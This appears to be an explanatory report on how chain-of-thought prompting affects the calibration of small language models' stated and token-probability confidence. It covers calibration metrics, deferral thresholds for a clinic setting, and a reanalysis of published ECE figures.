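# Does chain-of-thought prompting improve or worsen the calibration of small language models' confidence?

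## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model can give its answer with a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the answer is right. The scores are calibrated if they match how often answers with those scores are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard example: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

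Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out reasoning steps before it answers. This often makes answers more accurate, particularly on problems with several steps. The model's confidence scores may not become more trustworthy, however, because its accuracy could rise by ten points while its confidence rises by twenty. Researchers disagree about how the technique affects calibration in practice, especially for small models, and they do not all measure the same thing.

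### When to hand a question to a person

Suppose a clinic wants a language model to answer staff questions about patient records. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons such an organisation may keep the model on its own machines: European data-protection law restricts the transfer of health data outside the Union, a contract with a cloud provider needs lawyers and an IT team, and every cloud query costs money. However, local hardware can run only a small model, which gets more of the hard questions wrong. The clinic has no larger model to fall back on, but a nurse or doctor is nearby, so the software needs a rule for which answers to deliver and which questions to pass on to them.

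The simplest rule, given by Shen (2026) in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, is to deliver the answer if the confidence is at least a threshold τ and otherwise defer to a human. The choice of τ depends on how bad mistakes and interruptions are. Alkiek and colleagues express the loss from one deferral, μ, as a fraction of the loss from one delivered wrong answer. If a confidence of *c* is calibrated, delivering the answer has an expected loss of 1 − *c* and deferring has a loss of μ, so (leaving computing time aside) the software should defer whenever *c* is below 1 − μ. If interrupting the nurse is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.8.

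That derivation assumes the model's confidence is calibrated. If a model assigns 0.9 confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, all of those answers clear the threshold, but each has an expected loss of 0.4, twice that of asking the nurse.

### Direct and chain-of-thought prompts

A direct prompt asks for the answer with no written reasoning. A chain-of-thought prompt uses an instruction or a set of examples to make the model write reasoning steps before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version with examples. In its example question, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The direct prompt pairs this question with only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt also includes the reasoning that two cans of three make six, and five plus six makes 11. Both prompts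 then pose a new question, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys six more. Given the direct prompt, the model answers 27. Given the chain-of-thought prompt, it writes the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and then answers 9.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. They call the model twice, first to generate the reasoning and then to get the answer. The second prompt contains the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". For the direct baseline, they put a similar phrase straight after the question. This allows a clean comparison with and without reasoning, because the model, the question and the answer format stay fixed.

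A chain-of-thought prompt can ask for the model's confidence in the same response as its reasoning and answer, or in a later turn. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a single response. Its direct prompt was "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer", and its chain-of-thought prompt inserted "analyze step by step". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also tried two turns, in which the model first gave an explanation and a guess, and then gave a probability with the explanation still in its context. In another variant, the model reasoned after the guess and just before the probability. Reasoning at that point can change the confidence but not the answer, so this report does not count that variant as chain-of-thought prompting.

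### Where the confidence score comes from

Three kinds of score recur in this literature, and the cafeteria question can illustrate all of them. The numbers below are invented.

**Stated confidence** is a probability or score that the model writes in its output, such as "9, confidence 90%". Papers usually call it verbalized confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) introduced the idea as "verbalized probability". In one of its examples, the subtraction 952 − 55 is followed by the answer 897 and the confidence 61%. Shen asks for an answer letter and an integer in a fixed format, then divides the integer by 100. Stated confidence works through any text interface, but the number is itself generated text, and models tend to write high ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the score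 mixes whether the model is internally uncertain with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

**Answer-token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the token or tokens of its answer. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and anyone who runs the model locally can read these values. If the model assigns probability 0.7 to the token "9" where the answer begins, the score is 0.7. Multiple-choice questions suit the method well because each option is a single letter; *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) uses this format. The model usually assigns some probability to tokens that are not options, so researchers often rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the letters A to D receive 0.54, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, the total is 0.90, and dividing by 0.90 gives A a confidence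 of 0.60.

When an answer has several tokens, researchers must combine their probabilities into one score. Multiplying them tends to give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. Neither figure directly measures the probability that the answer is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

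**Sample agreement** is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. The idea goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which sampled many reasoning texts for one question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common answer. That answer's share of the samples then serves as its confidence score. If ten samples for the cafeteria question give 9 six times, 27 three times and 3 once, the score for the answer 9 is 0.6. Xiong and colleagues measure how many samples agree with an answer chosen beforehand, while other studies measure the share of the most frequent answer. The scale is also coarse when there are few samples. With five samples, for example, no score can fall between 0.6 and 0.8.

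A chain-of-thought prompt changes what these scores refer to. Write *x* for the question, *r* for a reasoning text and *a* for the answer. Then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r).$$

After a chain of thought, answer-token probability is *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*), the probability of answer *a* given question *x* and the one reasoning text *r* that the model wrote. Sample agreement estimates *p*(*a* | *x*), which averages that probability over all the reasoning texts the model could write, weighted by how likely each one is. A direct prompt produces no *r*, so the two scores estimate the same quantity for a one-token answer sampled at the model's own probabilities. Scores that match without reasoning can therefore differ once the model reasons, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

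### How to score the confidence

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*. No finite test can check this for every *p*, because most values occur once or never, so researchers usually group answers with similar confidence.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** does this with bins. In the common version, ten bins of equal width cover the range from 0 to 1. For each bin one takes the mean confidence and the accuracy, and the difference between them, ignoring its sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

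$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Lower values are better, and 0 is perfect.

**The overconfidence gap** is a cruder measure, equal to mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses "overconfidence" to mean confidence that exceeds accuracy on average. Unlike ECE, the gap can be negative, which indicates underconfidence.

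**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

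where *c*⁺ is the confidence of the correct answer and *c*⁻ that of the incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Many written definitions omit the term for ties. It matters for stated confidence, because a model that writes the same number every time would otherwise score 0 instead of 0.5.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

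$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is also better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration term squares the mismatch that ECE measures, resolution reflects how well the confidence values separate more accurate groups of answers from less accurate ones, and uncertainty depends only on accuracy. The score equals calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, so higher resolution lowers it.

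### Three models, ten questions each

Three imaginary models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Model B gives 0.9 to five answers, all of them right, and 0.8 to the other five, one of which is right. Model C gives every answer 0.6.

| | Overconfidence gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
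| Model B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.265 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Model A's ten answers all have a confidence of 0.9, so they fall in the same bin. Six are correct, which makes the accuracy 0.6 and the ECE 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. The AUROC is 0.5 because every correct answer ties with every incorrect one on confidence.

Model B's answers fall into two equal bins. The upper one has confidence 0.9 and accuracy 1.0, a difference of 0.1. The lower one has confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.2, a difference of 0.6. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. For the AUROC, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The five right answers at 0.9 have higher confidence than all four wrong ones, which contributes 20. The right answer at 0.8 ties with all four, and each tie counts as half, which adds 2. The AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

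Model C has a perfect ECE, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy yields zero ECE and gives right and wrong answers the same score.

If Model A is a small model under a direct prompt and Model B is the same model under a chain-of-thought prompt, then chain-of-thought raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.92 but worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.30 to 0.35. Two papers that each reported a different one of these measures would reach opposite conclusions about whether the prompt helped, without either containing an error. Even the overconfidence gap and ECE move in opposite directions. The gap shrinks because Model B is less confident on average, while ECE grows because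 Model B is underconfident in its good answers and far too confident in its bad ones.

With the clinic's threshold of 0.8, Models A and B each deliver all ten answers, four of them wrong, for a cost of 4. Model C never reaches the threshold, so all ten questions go to the nurse, for a cost of 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the clinic raised the threshold to 0.85, Model B would deliver five answers, all of them right, and defer the other five, for a cost of 5 × 0.2 = 1. To find that better threshold, the clinic needs some past questions with known answers. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026), a sales assistant that passes uncertain decisions to a salesperson, uses a similar method. It takes the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions on a validation set are wrong.

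Recalibration adjusts confidence scores after the fact, using a function fitted on labelled examples. If it changes Model B's 0.9 to 1.0 and its 0.8 to 0.2, the ECE on these ten questions drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.08. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because the order of the answers has not changed. Shen proves that no strictly increasing adjustment changes the AUROC. Changing Model A's 0.9 to 0.6 produces Model C. Model A gives every answer the same score, so no adjustment of that score can turn it into Model B. Rescaling can therefore often fix a poor ECE where labelled examples exist, but it cannot fix a poor AUROC.

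ECE can change with accuracy even when the model's confidence stays the same. If Model A had answered nine questions correctly while still writing 0.9 every time, its ECE would have been 0. A chain-of-thought prompt that raises accuracy towards a fixed high confidence will therefore lower ECE. The Brier score also changes with accuracy, because its uncertainty term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%.

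ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins. Shen uses ten bins of equal width, Liu and Du use fifteen, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins that hold equal numbers of answers. With only ten questions, putting one answer in each bin raises Model C's ECE from 0 to 0.48. The effect is smaller with hundreds of questions, but it doesn't disappear, so ECE values from studies with different binning are only roughly comparable.

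### Why ECE cannot be smaller than the overconfidence gap

ECE and the overconfidence gap obey a simple inequality, which Shen uses as a step in a proof about recalibration. The overall mean confidence is the average of the bin means, weighted by bin size, and the same goes for accuracy. So

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m).$$

The triangle inequality says that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Applied to the right-hand side, it gives

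$$\bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| = \text{ECE}.$$

The gap and the ECE are equal when a model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin, as with Model A, where both are 0.30. Model B is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other, so its errors partly cancel in the gap, which is 0.25, but add up in the ECE, which is 0.35.

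The inequality holds for any number or width of bins, so it can be used to check published figures. If a paper reports a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 55%, its ECE must be at least 0.37, and a reported ECE of 0.20 would be inconsistent with those figures. When a paper omits the mean confidence, the inequality gives a range for it. For example, an accuracy of 55% and an ECE of 0.10 mean that it lies between 0.45 and 0.65. The inequality also holds for averages over several datasets, provided that all the figures use the same weights.

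Correct figures can appear to violate the inequality. It holds only when the figures cover the same set of answers, and small models sometimes produce an answer without a readable confidence. Shen counts such answers towards accuracy but leaves them out of the calibration figures, so the two can cover slightly different sets. Definitions of ECE also differ. Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average of squared differences, which makes the floor the square of the gap. For Model A, that floor is 0.09, while the ordinary ECE is 0.30. Rounding explains discrepancies in the last digit.

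### Which models count as small, and which are trained to reason

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions before releasing it. This training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of output that people prefer. In this report, an instruction-tuned model is one that has had this training but no special training for long reasoning. Whether such a model writes out reasoning depends largely on the prompt, and a careful direct prompt explicitly rules it out. For example, Tian and colleagues tell the model to give only the guess and the probability, with "no other words or explanation".

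A reasoning-trained model has learned, by imitation or reinforcement learning, to produce long reasoning before it answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe a typical reinforcement learning set-up, in which an automatic checker compares the model's final answer with the known solution and rewards the model if the answer is correct. The reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model's confidence in it is 0.99 or 0.51.

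Several recent small models reason by default and have a switch to turn the reasoning off, which makes it easy to confuse the effect of a chain-of-thought prompt with the effect of reasoning training. For instance, Alkiek and colleagues run Qwen 3.5 4B in both modes. This model has four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is the usual measure of its size. Turning the reasoning off resembles changing from a chain-of-thought prompt to a direct one. But the model keeps its reasoning training in both modes, so the comparison cannot show how a reasoning prompt affects a model without that training.

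Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, observe that no universal threshold separates small models from large ones, and that published upper bounds range from roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), on models for phones, puts the typical limit at 3 billion, while *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) goes up to 12 billion and occasionally about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one user.

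Here a "small" model has up to about 14 billion parameters and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Shen's range has the same upper limit and starts at half a billion. The largest models in that range are 28 times the size of the smallest, so a model's exact size is more informative than the label "small". Parameter count can also mislead. For example, Liu and Du run a 35-billion-parameter model on a single desktop computer, which is feasible partly because only about 3 billion of the parameters are active at a time. That model exceeds every numerical limit above but comes close to meeting the hardware definition.

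## Why are small models overconfident even when they answer directly?

Measuring how a reasoning prompt changes a small model's confidence requires a baseline without the prompt. Shen provides the most complete measurements, from eleven instruction-tuned models in three families: Qwen2.5 at 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at 1 to 8 billion, and Gemma 3 at 1 to 12 billion. The models made 25,168 predictions on two multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, which contains grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions on which common misconceptions point to wrong answers. Shen's letter-and-number response format leaves no room for written reasoning, and ten of the eleven models followed it exactly in more than 96% of their responses.

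In TruthfulQA, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing the models. Otherwise, models that tend to choose A would have looked more accurate, and therefore better calibrated, than they were.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
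|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

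The larger models are much better calibrated, although their stated confidence is no lower. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all 22 combinations of model and task. Shen concludes that ECE falls with model size because accuracy rises towards stated confidence, which hardly changes.

Adding accuracy and ECE is one way to check this, since the sum equals mean confidence if a model is overconfident in every bin and exceeds it otherwise. Across Shen's 22 combinations, accuracy ranges from 22% to 92%, but the sum stays between 0.79 and 0.98. It doesn't drop for larger models either. For Gemma 3 on ARC, it is 0.94 at 1 billion parameters, 0.95 at 4 billion and 0.96 at 12 billion. Harder questions barely affect it. Qwen2.5 7B is 19 points less accurate on TruthfulQA than on ARC, but its ECE is 0.17 higher, so the sum only falls from 0.92 to 0.90. The one exception is the step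 from Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B on ARC, where accuracy rises from 66.5% to 75.0% but ECE also rises slightly, from 0.210 to 0.229, most likely because the 3B model states higher confidence.

Small models' stated confidence is similarly high with other prompts and questions. Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models on TruthfulQA, and their median confidence stayed at 0.90 to 0.95 while their accuracies ranged from 27% to 78%. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 trivia questions to seven models, one of them reasoning-trained. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, although most of them got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never stated a confidence below 50% in over 500 answers.

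Large models also state high confidence. Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% across the models they tested, and overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compared six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and found that the weakest were the most overconfident. In these results, small models differ from large ones mainly in that they are wrong more often.

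### The signal that stated confidence loses

Shen's models were also poor at giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones. AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, with a median of 0.53 across 22 values. All the models below 2 billion parameters were close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They tested five models, from Ministral 3 3B up to OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1, without asking any of them to state their confidence as a number. In the simplest of their nine methods, called P(True), the model first answers a question. It is then shown the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", with A for yes and B for no. The confidence score is the probability of A divided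 by the combined probability of A and B, so it measures how the model judges its answer rather than how likely it was to generate that answer.

With this method, AUROC depended little on model size. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, GPT-4.1 answered 42% correctly and Ministral 3 3B only 20%, but their AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.65. Ministral's AUROC was higher than GPT-4.1's on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects (0.67 against 0.62), but lower on TruthfulQA (0.57 against 0.71). Most surprisingly, GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion parameters, had an AUROC of about 0.50 on all three datasets.

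Kapikiran and colleagues describe self-evaluated confidence as "largely stable" across model sizes. They base this on the best of the nine methods for each model and dataset, chosen after seeing the results, which gives AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.74. Someone deploying a model would need labelled answers to choose a method this way, so the single-method figures are a fairer guide. These are still clearly better than Shen's. For the three models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, the median AUROC of P(True) is 0.67.

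The two studies are compatible, partly because they make different claims about calibration. Kapikiran and colleagues use the word, but they measure confidence only with AUROC, not ECE. AUROC ignores how high the confidence scores are overall, so their results don't conflict with Shen's finding that ECE is much worse in small models.

The second reason is that they measure confidence in different ways, from the model's token probabilities or from the number it writes. A small model's token probabilities can contain information about correctness that the written number does not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the clearest evidence, because it took both scores from the same five models on the same questions. It used MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question, and averaged over the prompt wordings that gave readable confidence. The models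 were right only 16% to 29% of the time, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than that. Answer-token probability was lower than stated confidence for every model, and so closer to actual accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.085 with answer-token probability and 0.625 with stated confidence. For Gemma 3 4B the figures were 0.497 and 0.783, so token probabilities can be badly overconfident too. On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two scores was small or went in either direction.

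Those figures concern ECE, which doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On that, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, notes that the entropy of the model's token probabilities (how widely they are spread) does substantially better than stated confidence. Cacioli likewise argues that the models contain information about which answers are right that is missing from the confidence they state. Part of Cacioli's evidence is that stated confidence, averaged over the models, was lower on harder questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50. This is weaker support than it seems, because an average of stated confidence can't show that the models contain information their stated confidence lacks. It shows that the rare low scores tend to fall on hard questions, and that pooling several models makes this visible.

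Ties explain some of the loss. If nine answers in ten have a confidence of 95% or more, many comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are ties or near-ties. Ties cannot explain all of it, because Shen's models used about 20 different confidence values on average, and the variation was only weakly related to whether the answers were right.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers took questions that Qwen2.5 3B had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another before it stated its confidence. Confidence dropped even when the replacement was an equally plausible wrong answer. They concluded that stated confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to, and hardly at all on whether that answer is true. Such a model would state high confidence in almost any answer of its own.

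The size of the loss is uncertain because no study here measures AUROC for both scores on the same small models and questions that Shen used. Kapikiran and colleagues used newer models and open-ended questions, and had another language model judge the answers. These differences may explain some of the gap between their results and Shen's.

### How accuracy alone could produce a difference between sizes

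If stated confidence hardly moves, a simple account of reasoning prompts follows. If a reasoning prompt changes mean confidence *c* by Δ*c* and accuracy *a* by Δ*a*, then

$$\text{new gap} = (c - a) + \Delta c - \Delta a.$$

An overconfident model becomes less overconfident whenever its accuracy rises by more than its confidence. For example, a model with a stated confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.50 under a direct prompt has a gap of 0.40. If a reasoning prompt raises accuracy to 0.70 and confidence stays the same, the gap shrinks to 0.20. If the prompt instead raises confidence to 0.95 without changing accuracy, the gap widens to 0.45.

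Suppose the prompt raises confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 in both a large model and a small one, but only the large model becomes more accurate, going from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.40 to 0.25 in the large model and grows from 0.40 to 0.45 in the small one. Reasoning therefore improves the large model's calibration and worsens the small model's, even though the prompt raises their confidence equally. On the accuracy account, this is how differences between sizes arise, and reasoning prompts help calibration wherever they help accuracy.

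On the evidence available in 2022, the account would have led us to expect a sharp split by model size. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and that it made most models below 10 billion less accurate. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, it raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9%, but lowered PaLM 8B's from 4.9% to 4.1% and that of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 4.0% to 2.4%. The small models wrote chains that the researchers called "fluent but illogical", and many of them repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. There were exceptions, such as PaLM 8B's rise from 55.1% to 75.2% on a task about whether statements about sports are plausible.

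Small models have improved a lot since then. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. Median accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 28% when they asked for the answer alone to 92% with a reasoning prompt. They also compared models of different sizes within eight series, each from a single developer and generation. Reasoning made the smallest model less accurate in none to three of the eight series, depending on the benchmark and on how they obtained the direct answer. On GSM8K, the gain from reasoning grew with size in only three or four series, so we can no longer assume that a larger model benefits more.

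The accuracy gain from chain-of-thought depends heavily on the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small models on 25 tasks with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised mean accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The largest gains were in arithmetic and in tracking objects as they change places. Both models got worse at recommending films and at spotting humorous edits to the names of artists and films.

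The table below applies the accuracy account to some of these results. The Llama accuracies come from Mehrafarin and Konstas, and the Ministral accuracies come from Ariel and colleagues. Neither study measured confidence, so the gaps are hypothetical and assume a stated confidence of 0.90 under both prompts.

| Model and task | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with reasoning | Direct gap at 0.90 | Gap with reasoning at 0.90 |
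|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 24% | 94% | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sports statements | 74% | 79% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Ministral 3 8B, HotpotQA | 55% | 55% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film recommendation | 63% | 53% | 0.27 | 0.37 |

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The same Ministral model would go from severe overconfidence to slight underconfidence on maths, but would not change on HotpotQA. A calibration study using only maths problems could therefore find that reasoning helps small models greatly, while one using factual questions could find no benefit.

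ARC-Challenge, one of Shen's two benchmarks, is closer to the second case. Karmakar and Chatterjee had their five small models reason through its questions and then answer with a single option letter. Mean accuracy was 0.808, compared with 0.796 over four direct prompts. A gain of about one percentage point would barely reduce a model's overconfidence, and a slight rise in stated confidence would cancel the effect.

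The direct baseline can also be misleading. When Ariel and colleagues asked their models for "only the final answer", 43% of the replies on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of those long replies contained a real reasoning step. The "direct" accuracy then already includes some of the benefit of reasoning, so the comparison understates the effect of the chain-of-thought prompt on accuracy and, on this account, on ECE. Shen's strict answer format largely avoids this problem.

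### What follows for ECE and for AUROC

This account predicts that if a model is overconfident in every bin and its stated confidence stays fixed, ECE should fall by 0.01 for each percentage point of accuracy that reasoning adds. Once accuracy exceeds the fixed confidence, further gains should make calibration worse. Some evidence fits this turning point. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues found larger models to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident on both. A fixed confidence of 0.90 would produce that pattern if accuracy exceeded 90% only for larger models on easy tasks.

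The prediction fails if a reasoning prompt makes an overconfident model more accurate but its ECE still goes up. In that case, the model's confidence must have changed too, either by rising more than accuracy or by spreading out so that it is too low for some answers and too high for others. Shen's data can't rule this out, because they show only that confidence stays roughly constant across models under direct prompts. A single model's confidence could still change after it has written several paragraphs supporting its answer.

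We can't use this account to predict how reasoning would change AUROC. Taken literally, it means that every answer gets the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5 with or without reasoning. Any change must come from how confidence varies between answers. If models wrote lower numbers after muddled reasoning, AUROC would rise, but if every chain ended in an assured conclusion, it would stay close to 0.5. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily come with higher AUROC. Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of only 0.509 on ARC, where it got 89.2% right, and 0.640 on TruthfulQA, where it got 67.1% right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling their successes from their failures, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

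## What happens to a small model's confidence when it is told to reason step by step?

Testing the accuracy account requires asking one small model the same questions with and without a reasoning prompt. Few published experiments do this with models under 14 billion parameters, and most of those leave out accuracy or AUROC.

### Forty-seven trick questions

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, wrote 47 questions meant to trip up a hasty reader. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. The tempting answer is that it reaches the top on day 10, but it gets there on day 8, before it can slide back. They tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each question under four instructions, running each combination with three random seeds. After every response, they asked the model for its confidence on a scale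 from 0 to 1.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Published ECE | Possible ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 | 0.493–0.585 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 | 0.249–0.287 |
| Give a structured step-by-step solution | 65.3% | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 | 0.336–0.358 |
| Try several approaches and check the work | 73.9% | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 | 0.245–0.277 |

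Mean confidence here is accuracy plus the gap. According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". Its main evidence is that the published expected calibration error (ECE) more than doubles when the model reasons briefly. The researchers suggest that a short chain of thought commits the model to its first guess.

Those ECE values cannot be right if they describe the same answers as the rest of the table, because all four are below the overconfidence gap, the last by a factor of 17. Averaging over seeds doesn't explain this. Defining ECE with squared differences doesn't either, because three of the four values would still be too low.

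One possible cause, though this is only a guess, is a programming error at the upper edge of the top bin. All eleven wrong answers the paper gives as examples have a confidence of exactly 1.0. If the top bin ran from 0.9 up to but not including 1.0, the calculation would leave out every answer with that confidence, and the ECE would be far too small.

The other figures are enough to recover the ECE fairly precisely. Add up the weighted errors of the overconfident bins and call the total *O*, then do the same for the underconfident bins and call it *U*. The gap is *O* − *U* and the ECE is *O* + *U*, so the ECE exceeds the gap by 2*U*. Accuracy in a bin is at most 1, so *U* cannot be larger than 1 minus the mean confidence. Therefore

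$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; \text{gap} + 2\,(1 - \text{mean confidence}).$$

Confidence was so close to 1 that ECE must fall within a narrow range, shown in the last column. ECE was at least 0.49 when the model answered directly and at most 0.28 when it reasoned at length, so reasoning improved calibration in this experiment, contrary to the paper's subtitle. Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points and mean confidence by only 3, much as the accuracy account predicts.

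The dip in the third row probably means little. Eight percentage points is about four of the 47 questions, and the researchers do not claim that the differences between levels are statistically significant.

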